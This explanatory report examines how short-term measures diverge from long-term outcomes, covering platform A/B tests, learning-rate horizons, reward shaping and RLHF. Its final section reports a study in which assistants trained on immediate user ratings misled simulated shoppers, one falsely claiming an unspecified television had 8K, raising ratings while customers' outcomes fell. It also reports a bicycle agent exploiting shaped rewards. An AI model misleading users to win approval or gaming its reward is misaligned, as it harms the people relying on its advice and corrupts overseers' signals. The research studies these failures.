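A persistence of 1 would mean that all of the gain in calculus carried over to later courses, and 0 would mean that none of it did. Taken literally, −0.14 means that a professor who raises calculus results by 0.05 standard deviations lowers later results by 0.007, which is hardly noticeable. The covariance was also not statistically significant. The estimate is therefore not good evidence that professors who raise exam results harm later learning, though it suggests that little of the benefit lasts. Carrell and West cite other studies, of schoolteachers, in which 20 to 50 per cent of the effect on test scores remained after a year.

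Some of Carrell and West's other results point more strongly to a trade-off. Students of senior professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers but better in later courses. Students also gave higher ratings to professors who raised calculus results and lower ratings to those who raised later ones. The professor who ranked last for later results came seventh for calculus results and sixth for student ratings. Across all the professors, the rankings for calculus and later results had a correlation of −0.68. But these comparisons use estimates of each professor's effect, and errors in the two estimates may be related, which could exaggerate the trade-off.

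Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may stick closely to the tested material, while experienced ones teach the material more broadly. Every professor sees the exam in advance, so teaching to it would be easy. But Carrell and West present this explanation as speculation, and they did not observe the classes.

Nobody changed the professors' incentives during the study, so it cannot show that pressure weakened the link. The link was already weak under the academy's usual incentives. If the academy started promoting professors for their students' calculus results, it would have little reason to expect better engineering results, even if no professor taught differently.

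## Effects that arrive late: evidence from online platforms

The Air Force Academy study compared professors' effects on one exam with their effects on later courses. Online platforms can make the same kind of comparison with millions of people. In an A/B test, a company gives a randomly chosen group of users a changed version of its service and compares them with users who keep the old version. If the test runs long enough, the company can measure the treatment effect on the same quantity, such as visits, after a week, a month and a year. The short-term signal is then an early measurement of the long-term value itself, but the early and late effects may still differ.

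### Why early and late effects differ

Some effects fade because the change stops being new. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, tested badges, the marks on an app's icon that show that something is waiting for the user. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent, but the gain shrank to 2.5 per cent over the test, which ran for more than a year.

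Other changes pull demand forward. Suppose a shop that normally sells 100 kettles a week offers a discount for one week and sells 130, but 20 of the extra buyers would otherwise have bought a kettle the following week. Sales then drop to 80 in the second week, so the discount has added 10 sales over the two weeks, although a one-week test would have counted 30.

Users also learn from experience, which can strengthen or weaken an effect. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this gain kept growing during a test of more than four months.

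A change can also use up people's attention or trust. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes how this happens with notifications, which Instagram's models choose partly by how likely the recipient is to click. This can mean sending people more and more notifications about the same few accounts. Over time the notifications start to feel like spam, and people become more likely to turn them off and so miss even the good ones sent later.

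Late effects come from the company's own algorithms as well as from users, because the algorithms learn from the data that a change produces. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) lists this cause alongside novelty and user learning. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) also covers how advertisers respond.

### Extra notifications, month by month

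Suppose an app receives 100 visits a month and starts to send extra notifications. These raise visits by 10 per cent at once, but they also annoy people, and the audience that still responds shrinks by 2 per cent a month. The number of visits in month t is

visits = 110 × 0.98^(t − 1)

| Month | Visits in that month | Running total, compared with no extra notifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | +10.0 |
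| 3 | 105.6 | +23.4 |
| 5 | 101.5 | +28.4 |
| 6 | 99.4 | +27.9 |
| 10 | 91.7 | +6.1 |
| 11 | 89.9 | −4.0 |
| 12 | 88.1 | −15.9 |

A four-week test measures only the first month's gain. Monthly visits fall below their old level in month six, and in month eleven the running total falls below what it would have been at the old level.

Tracking monthly visits would not protect the company from this loss. By the end of month six, when visits had just dipped below 100, its audience would already have shrunk by 11 per cent. If the company then stopped the extra notifications, visits would fall to about 89 a month, which could look like proof that the notifications had been working. A new four-week test among the remaining users would also show a benefit, since the notifications would still raise their visits by 10 per cent. The company could repeat the test every month and get the same result while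 its audience kept shrinking.

### Reversals that companies have measured

For more than a year, Facebook ran an experiment in which it filtered out notifications that it did not consider relevant to the recipient. Sigerson and colleagues report, without giving effect sizes, that users whose notifications were filtered at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but spent more after a year.

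Instagram avoided the early loss when it cut notifications. According to Meta (2022), it stopped choosing notifications by the probability of a click and instead chose those that most changed what people did. It sent far fewer, and engagement did not decline. The old rule had the same fault as the targets for job training centres. Someone who opens the app ten times a day will probably click on a notification, but would have opened the app anyway.

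Another Facebook experiment used a holdout, a randomly chosen group that a company keeps off a change for a long time to measure late effects. Facebook's normal ranking penalised several kinds of low-quality post. The holdout group's ranking had fewer of these penalties, and the most important ones missing were those for clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report two results in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. After one month, according to an internal Facebook document from 2019, the holdout group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, according to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, it was less active than other users. Without a figure for the later loss, or any measurements in between, we cannot tell how large the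 harm was or when it began to outweigh the gain.

YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A company that decided after three weeks would have abandoned the change. This account comes from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer quoted in a business book, and again the size of the late effect is missing.

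*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) offers an explanation that fits both cases. Clicks and similar reactions measure immediate appeal, which is a good guide to the value of jokes and pictures because people can judge them on the spot. But a reader can't tell from a headline whether the article will be true or worth reading. Cunningham argues that if shops sold apples by their looks alone, we would get beautiful apples with little taste. Readers gradually learn to distrust the most intriguing headlines, but they never learn to identify the false ones perfectly, so clickbait keeps attracting clicks while making the service less worth visiting.

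The best-documented case comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which deliberately gave some users worse results for 47 days in early 2011. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, followed 2.2 million people, about half of whom got results from an older, weaker ranking program. On the first day, the users with worse results made over 2 per cent more distinct queries per session than the control group, because they had to rephrase their searches. The change would have looked like a success to anyone who judged it by the number of queries. Sessions per user also rose for three days before they began to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, users with the worse results were active on 0.335 per cent fewer days.

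That average is small partly because the change often left the top three results alone, and few people look further down. Song and colleagues therefore picked out about 10,400 people from both groups who, after the third week, had searched for something on which the weaker program did much worse. Those who got the bad results had 5 per cent fewer sessions over the next few days, and 20 per cent fewer at the worst point. The share of their queries that were for a known website also rose from around 40 per cent to as much as 64 per cent, apparently because they still trusted Bing to find sites such as Facebook but took harder questions elsewhere.

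### How Google measured what users had learned

A long test alone does not show what users have learned. Suppose a company shows one group more advertisements for three months, and their clicks per advertisement fall. The fall could partly reflect the season, or other changes in the advertising system that interact with the test. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, could not remove these influences statistically, because what users learn often has a much smaller effect than the change being tested. So they designed two comparisons that isolate the learning.

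The first is a post-period, in which Google gives both groups the same service again after the test ends. Any remaining difference between them must come from what they experienced during the test. In the notification example, a post-period after the first month would show the treated group making 98 visits for every 100 in the control group, so even a four-week test can give a warning if the company keeps measuring after it ends. But this 2 per cent drop is only a fifth the size of the 10 per cent gain, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many users.

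A post-period gives no answer until the test is over. The second comparison gives one every day. One group gets the new version throughout. Each day Google also draws a fresh group of people who normally get the old version, and shows them the new version for that day only. Both groups see the same thing that day, but one has had weeks of practice with it. (Google identifies people by cookies, small files stored in their browsers, so in practice it compares browsers.)

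Hohnhold and colleagues used these methods, mostly in studies of about three months, to measure how people's willingness to click on search advertisements changed. People became more willing to click on later advertisements after seeing good ones and less willing after seeing bad ones. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, this willingness moved towards a new level along an exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.

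On smartphones the learning was strong enough that Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Revenue clearly fell at first. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015) reports that the long-run effect on revenue was neutral, although the researchers' other account of this work calls the business impact positive. Even if the effect was neutral, a company that judged the cut by its early revenue would have rejected a change that users preferred and that left long-run revenue intact.

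The exponential curve also shows how much a short test can miss. If learning has a half-life of h days, then

effect after t days = immediate effect + final learned effect × (1 − 0.5^(t/h))

Sigerson and colleagues report that changes in ranking on social media affect the number of daily users gradually, with a half-life of around a month. Suppose a change immediately adds 1 per cent to daily users, but user learning eventually takes away 3.5 per cent, with a half-life of 30 days. On day 14, learning has taken away 0.97 per cent, so the change still shows a gain of 0.03 per cent. After three months, seven-eighths of the learning has happened and the net loss is about 2.1 per cent, close to the final loss of 2.5 per cent.

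Some learning is slower. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) found that listeners on the music service Pandora were three times as sensitive to advertising over 21 months as a month-long test would have suggested.

### How often effects change sign

Most experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought sign reversals were rare, and the group agreed that published work exaggerates how often they happen, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper than an effect that stays the same.

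Published comparisons suggest that early results usually agree with later ones. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. In Netflix's comparison of 200 tests, the results at two weeks and at two months led to the same decision 95 per cent of the time. Of the 70 early measures that Zito and colleagues compared in more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, the early effect on the company's main metric correlated best with the late effect on that metric. Errors shared by the early and late measurements may explain some of this correlation.

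Tests of ranking by predicted engagement, the practice that critics of social media most often call short-sighted, also support the experts' view. Cunningham and colleagues report that users given a chronological feed instead became less active than other users. If engagement ranking wore people out, they should gradually have become more active. In a Facebook test in 2018, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3 per cent after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent over three months by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Twitter began a much longer comparison in 2016, and a paper published in 2022 found that users with the chronological feed were seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

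The normal feeds in these tests also penalised low-quality posts, so the results show that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back when a company corrects for quality. The tests didn't measure what would happen without those corrections, but Facebook's holdout suggests that the early gain would not last.

The workshop's participants named three kinds of change whose effects are more likely to reverse. One is a change to the quality or relevance of what people see, as in the Facebook, YouTube and Bing cases. Another is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing on services such as Airbnb, where customers book some nights months ahead and others at the last minute, so a short test can misrepresent total bookings. In these cases, either people find out only later what they have received or lost, or the company sees only part of the demand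 at first. The risk of reversal is much smaller for a change such as a new button colour.

### How far this should reassure a company

Reversals can be rare among the changes that a company tests and still be common among those it adopts. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes. In 950 of them, the late effect equals the early effect, and the early effects follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 50 use up users' trust, which raises their average early effect to 1.5 with the same standard deviation, but all of them eventually do harm. If the company adopts every change with an early effect above 1.5, it will adopt about 63 of the ordinary changes and 25 of the harmful ones. Harmful changes then make up 5 per cent of the tests but 28 per cent of the adopted changes. If the company raises the threshold to 2, the harmful share of adopted changes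 rises to 42 per cent.

Microsoft also counts a reversal only when the effect is statistically significant in both directions. The early rise in sessions in the Bing experiment would not qualify, because the difference in sessions was not significant in either direction until almost two weeks had passed. This standard will nearly always miss a small early gain followed by a small late loss.

Most of the evidence covers weeks or a few months, but the holdout without clickbait penalties showed its loss after two years. A comparison of its results at two weeks and two months might well have found perfect agreement. Sigerson and colleagues identified at least seven platforms that run some single-feature tests for three months or longer, but these are a tiny and unusual fraction of the thousands of tests each large platform runs. Teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large in either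 direction, and are especially quick to stop one that looks bad. They reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. As a result, companies know least about changes that start badly and end well. YouTube's test of tabloid videos would have looked like an ordinary failure if it had ended at three weeks.

Most of the people who wrote the workshop paper work at platforms or used to. This is a strength because they have seen many unpublished experiments. But outsiders cannot check much of what they say, and they are judging methods that their own employers rely on. They acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, and ask for a catalogue that includes typical changes as well as major ones.

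Early effects may also stop predicting late ones once a team starts optimising for the early metric. One participant gave the example of a company whose past experiments show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. This would do little to raise activity on day 60 unless that happened to be a notification day, and the team could not detect the problem from the old correlation.

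The workshop set aside the combined effect of many changes, which may matter more than any single reversal. Suppose a company adopts ten changes, each of which raises visits by 1 per cent at once and shrinks the audience by 0.2 per cent a month. Together they have almost the same effect as the extra notifications, and visits are about 12 per cent lower after a year. Each change on its own has almost no net effect on visits at six months and lowers them by only 1.2 per cent after a year, so ten separate six-month tests could show no harm.

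A holdout that goes without all ten changes would reveal the loss. Facebook and other platforms keep such holdouts to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. For that paper, Collis and several co-authors, some of them at Meta, used a Facebook holdout begun in 2013, in which a random set of users saw no advertisements in their feeds. They measured how much users valued the service by paying them to deactivate their accounts, and found no significant difference between those with and without advertisements. This is good evidence against the idea that years of advertising must use up users' goodwill, although people who had already left Facebook because of the advertisements could not take part.

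Even a permanent holdout misses some late effects, because its members share the platform with everyone else. When a platform rewards clickbait, publishers write more of it, and people who might have posted something better go elsewhere. Cunningham thinks Facebook lost many of its best creators in roughly this way, after it let copied posts spread. A holdout of 1 per cent of users has almost no influence on what publishers write. Its members would see the same worsening supply of posts as other users, so comparing the two groups would miss most of this harm.

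## Maximising one step at a time, and when that is safe

The company that repeated its notification test every month kept getting the same favourable result, because each test began with the audience that its earlier decisions had left. In a sequential decision problem like this, each choice has an immediate result and also changes the starting point for the next choice. A greedy rule picks the option with the best immediate result. In some problems this works as well in the long run as planning ahead, and a simple model of how neural networks learn shows which ones.

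### Why a greedy learning rate shrinks too fast

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Each step uses a small random sample of the data to estimate which direction reduces the loss fastest, then moves the parameters that way. The learning rate sets how far they move. Software can tune the learning rate automatically, but testing each setting with a full training run takes a lot of computation, so researchers often judged settings by the loss a few steps later. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this leads to learning rates that are far too small, and called the problem short-horizon bias.

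Their model is a noisy quadratic. In each direction, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, and the curvature h sets how steeply. Because each step uses a random sample, the best setting appears to be in a slightly different place each time, with variance σ². If m is the average squared distance from the true best setting, a step with learning rate α changes it to

(1 − αh)² × m + α²h²σ²

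The first term shrinks as the step makes progress, and the second is the noise that the step lets in. The greedy learning rate, which gives the lowest expected loss after one step, is

α = (sum of h²m) / (sum of h³(m + σ²))

with both sums taken over all directions.

This example has two directions. The steep one has h = 1, σ² = 1 and m = 1, and the shallow one has h = 0.01, no noise and m = 100. Each contributes ½ × h × m = 0.5 to the loss, excluding the unavoidable loss from noise. The table compares the greedy rule with a patient schedule that keeps the learning rate at 1 for 150 steps and then lowers it to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/51.

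| Steps taken | Loss, greedy | Loss, patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The greedy learning rate starts at about 0.5, falls to 0.06 after 20 steps and ends near 0.02. Small steps quickly reduce the jitter in the steep direction, which lowers the loss immediately, but they make little progress in the shallow direction, where 200 steps remove only 13 per cent of the loss. The patient schedule covers the shallow distance first and removes the jitter at the end. Someone who compared the two at step 150 would still choose the greedy rule, but the patient schedule overtakes it at step 151.

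Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. The greedy rule ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the final step.

Greedy steps are optimal when there is only one direction. A greedy step changes m to mσ²/(m + σ²), which increases with m, so the lowest loss now always leads to the lowest loss later. The same is true with many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise. Greedy steps are also optimal when there is no noise, even if the curvatures differ, as long as the rule also sets the momentum, which is how much of the previous step's movement is carried over.

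When there is noise and the curvatures differ, the loss no longer shows how good a position is, because a loss of 0.5 takes a few steps to remove in the steep direction but hundreds in the shallow one.

Real networks behaved much the same way. Wu and colleagues tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that recognised handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned to look 100 steps ahead gave a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for all 20,000. The networks' error rates differed less drastically. Using the same sample of data for every step of the look-ahead removed the noise but caused the opposite problem, with learning rates so large that training became unstable.

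Looking further ahead helps, but in the same experiment, looking 1,000 steps ahead still gave noticeably worse results on new digits than the longer horizons did. In 2021 Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein published persistent evolution strategies, a method that needs less computation. It makes small random changes to the settings and updates the settings after each short stretch of training, but keeps a running total of the changes so that each update accounts for how earlier changes affected later losses. This removes the bias from cutting the run into short pieces. They used the method to tune training settings and to train programs that train networks.

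### A better score at one stage and a worse model at the next

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. Developers usually follow a greedy rule, taking the best-scoring model from one stage into the next.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested that rule on OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with public snapshots from throughout pretraining. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on the same conversations, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. It performed about as well as the snapshot from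 1.5 trillion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so the finding does not mean that developers of larger models should stop at the same point.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the same random change to its parameters did. At first the model improved faster than this damage grew, but later the damage grew faster. The loss after the change therefore fell and then rose, even though the loss before the change kept falling.

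The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining, as the patient schedule does, to reduce the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate constant. The table compares their models with the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate.

| Effect of a constant learning rate | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
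|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text after pretraining | 0.071 higher | 0.127 higher |
| Average test score before fine-tuning | 1.7 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| Average test score after fine-tuning | 0.3 points higher | 1.1 points higher |

A gain of 0.3 points is small, but when the researchers added another training stage before fine-tuning, a constant learning rate again did better, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. Lowering the rate at the end is right if training stops there, but if fine-tuning follows, the drop in loss is a short-term gain that makes the model a worse starting point.

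Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, explain this by sharpness, which is how strongly a model's predictions change when its parameters move slightly. Two of the models they studied had trained at a constant learning rate that fell only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of the two, a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning also began to erase much more of what the model could do once the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the cause is the falling rate, not the number of tokens alone, though they acknowledge their evidence is partly correlational. Springer's small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. That suggests the number of tokens matters too, but a longer run also spends more steps at low rates, so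 the experiment does not fully separate the two causes.

### Adding the value of the next position

Choosing one step at a time becomes safe if the chooser adds the worth of the next position to the immediate reward. A value function gives the expected total of future reward from each position, or state. The optimal value function, V*, assumes that all later choices will be the best ones available. Rewards further away usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by g^t, where g is a discount between 0 and 1. The rule is to take the action with the highest

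immediate reward + g × expected V* of the next state

This sum is the highest expected total reward from starting with that action, because V* includes the expected reward from the best later choices. The action with the highest sum is therefore the first step of a best plan, and the same reasoning applies at the next state.

In the notification example, extra notifications add 10 per cent to visits but shrink the audience by 2 per cent a month. If g is 0.99 a month and the company never sends them, its 100 visits a month are worth 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 in total.

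| Choice this month | Visits this month | Discounted value of later visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra notifications | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Extra notifications | 110 | 9,702 | 9,812 |

A team that judged by this month's visits would send the notifications, and if it did so every month the total would be only 3,691. A team that also subtracted 99 visits for each monthly visit the audience lost would make the right choice from a single month's data. (A far-sighted overseer who approves or rejects each step supplies much the same correction.)

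If the discount g were below 5/6, the extra notifications would be the better choice, because the later losses would count too little to outweigh the early gain. Even an exact value function can favour short-term gains if its discount is too low for the outcome that people care about.

### What errors in the value function cost

In practice V* has to be estimated. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much the errors can cost. Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than e, and let L be the largest loss from any state. The chooser takes a worse action only if it looks at least as good as the best one. The estimates can make the worse action's next state look better by e and the best action's next state look worse by e, so a single mistake costs at most 2ge. Later mistakes cost at most L more, discounted by g. This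 gives

L ≤ 2ge + gL, and therefore L ≤ 2ge / (1 − g)

At g = 0.99 the limit is 198e.

For the app, V* is 10,000 with the full audience and 9,800 after one month of extra notifications. If the company's estimate is 95 too low for the first and 95 too high for the second, sending the notifications looks very slightly better. Each error is less than 1 per cent, but together they lead to the wrong choice, which loses 188 visits, or almost exactly 2ge.

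The limit for errors of this size is 198 × 95, or 18,810, which is more than the app's visits are worth in total. It is this high because it allows for the same mistake at every step. That could happen in a shop that faces the same two choices every day, but not in the app, because its audience changes. To be misled again in the second month, the company would need to overestimate the value of the next, smaller audience by about 280.

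Using the limit also requires knowing e, and therefore V*. Singh and Yee describe a way to bound e without V*, by comparing the estimate for each state with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted estimate for the next state. If the two never differ by more than d, then e is at most d/(1 − g). At g = 0.99, the loss could then be as much as 19,800d, so with a long horizon, d must be very small to guarantee a small loss.

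A plan that loses only a little value may still fail completely. Singh and Yee point out that if a task's only reward comes from reaching a distant goal and the discount factor is low, a plan that never reaches the goal can have nearly the same value as one that does.

### Why taking the maximum inflates the estimates

Learning algorithms often estimate the value of a state by taking the highest estimate among its actions. The optimizer's curse makes that estimate too high, and the excess builds up over a sequence of decisions.

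Suppose every state offers three actions worth nothing, the estimates of their values have errors like those in Smith and Winkler's example, and each update brings new errors. Taking the highest of the three estimates overvalues a state by 0.85 on average. The algorithm multiplies this excess by the discount factor, g = 0.99, and adds it to the estimate for every action leading to that state. Taking the maximum among those actions adds another 0.85, and the larger total passes back to earlier states in the same way. The overestimate of each action's value levels off at 0.85 × g/(1 − g), or about 84, although the true value is zero.

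Overestimating every action by 84 would not affect which one the algorithm chooses. As with the health trials, the choice gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others, usually because the algorithm has rarely tried those actions. An algorithm that can try them will correct its estimates, but one that learns only from old records cannot.

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy called double Q-learning. It keeps two sets of estimates based on different experience, and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it. In the example with three worthless actions, the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages zero, because its errors didn't influence the choice. When the actions differ in value, the method tends to underestimate the value of the best action, because the first set sometimes picks a worse one.

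### Early rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A correct reward may still arrive too late to learn from. A program learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal may fall many times before reaching it, so designers add early rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a program given such rewards learned to ride in circles, because it could collect them again on every lap.

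Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of early reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number, P, called its potential, and adds the following reward to a move from state s to state s′:

g × P(s′) − P(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

(gP₁ − P₀) + g(gP₂ − P₁) + g²(gP₃ − P₂) + … = g^T × P_T − P₀

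Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −P₀ remains, and that was fixed before the first action. This shifts the total of every policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, adds that a nearly optimal policy stays exactly as close to the best as it was.

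For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With no discount, moving a metre closer earns 1 and moving a metre away loses 1, so a full lap earns nothing in total. Every route to the goal from 10 metres away earns 10 in total, however winding it is.

Shaping needs more care when a run can end in a fall. If the rider falls 4 metres from the goal, the additions so far total 6, while a fall at 9 metres would have earned only 1. Shaping would then favour some failures over others, and could make a risky dash look better than a slow, safe ride. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), preventing this requires every state where a run can end to have a potential of zero. The fall at 4 metres then adds a final 4, and the fall at 9 metres a final 9, so both total 10. This final addition removes the difference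 in credit for progress, even though it rewards the rider for falling. The original reward alone then determines which endings are better.

A poor guess for the potential doesn't change the best policy, but a good one makes learning much easier. If the potential equals V*, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so maximising the shaped reward one step at a time is safe. For the app, the shaped rewards are then 0 without extra notifications and −188 with them.

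### What shaping requires and what it cannot fix

The shaping term must use the same discount as the original reward, or the potentials will not cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that adding any reward that is not a difference of potentials can change the best policy in some environments. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives two examples. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route is best, and a small bonus at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

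Sources differ on whether the potential may change during learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential is updated together with the policy. The cancellation explains both claims. The potentials cancel if the number subtracted on leaving a state equals the number added on entering it. If the program revises the state's potential in between, this leaves a remainder that the policy can influence.

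Training methods for language models often meet these conditions only roughly. *TACO* (2026), a method for teaching models when to use tools, rewards a model according to how much the correctness of its answer changes after it uses a tool. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but the method then rescales rewards across groups of answers, so *TACO* treats the theory as support for the approach, not as a guarantee.

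The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not how quickly a program finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for common learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial value estimates. If those estimates are too low, a program may take exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time, because low estimates do little to encourage exploration. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that this kind of shaping sped up learning only marginally, though it was much less sensitive than ordinary bonuses to the size of the bonus.

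Shaping preserves the original reward's faults as well as its merits. If the app's designers want people to find the service useful but reward clicks on notifications, the best policy after shaping will still be the one that gets the most clicks. A good potential will only help the program find that policy sooner.

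## AI assistants trained on immediate approval

AI developers face the same problem when the reward is people's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. First, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

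An answer with a one-point lead should therefore win 73 per cent of comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

People usually rate an assistant's answers during a conversation or at the end of it. A user who asks which television to buy has to rate the advice before seeing the result, so the rating is partly a forecast of how useful the advice will be. Users base that forecast largely on what the assistant has just told them. The assistant can therefore raise the rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic about bad advice. The second method is easy because it takes only a change of wording, and it raises the rating without improving the advice.

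### Christiano's argument about easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that better AI will make this kind of problem worse. If we want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, we can try many messages, see which ones work and use more of those. But if we want to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error is not enough, because we can't quickly see which attempts succeeded. We have to understand what we are doing and why it should help.

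Machine learning can search far more strategies than people can, so it helps most with goals that have quick feedback. Christiano expects the proxies we set up for harder goals to fail gradually. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe may at first prevent more crime, but may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

Christiano concedes that for a while people will notice such failures and repair the proxies. His pessimistic conclusion depends on the further claim that the repairs will eventually become too complicated for people to reason about, and will themselves need trial and error against some easily measured goal. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, doubts that this outcome is likely enough to worry about, though it does not call its objections decisive. The danger depends largely on whether people can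 use later outcomes in training before the damage is done, which researchers have begun to test.

### Shopping advice that pleased customers and misled them

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, a simulated user chose one of three options or none. Each option had a price and eight other features, such as a television's resolution. The assistant could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. Some listings left a feature unspecified.

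The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users. It compared conversations with two assistants and chose the assistant whose service it judged more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task, used 10,000 for training and kept the rest for validation.

They scored the user's true utility as follows:

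- 0 for choosing nothing
- −1 for choosing an option that does not meet the user's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement, divided by the price the user paid

In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one. Options A and C both had 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing did not give a resolution. If B lacks 8K, buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought B.

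As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell below zero. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1. PPO trains the assistant against a reward model, and DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

| Training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
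| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| PPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that between 71 and 86 per cent of the customers bought something that did not meet their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing. Ratings stayed close to the maximum, so a developer who looked only at them would have thought the assistant almost perfect. When Llama-3-8B gave advice on restaurants and courses, satisfaction also rose while utility fell.

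### Collecting the rating after the outcome

The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It changes when the evaluator gives the rating:

1. The user talks to the assistant.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying option B.
3. A world model, a program that predicts what happens next, simulates the result of that decision.
4. The evaluator sees the result and then rates the assistant.
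5. Training proceeds as usual on these later ratings.

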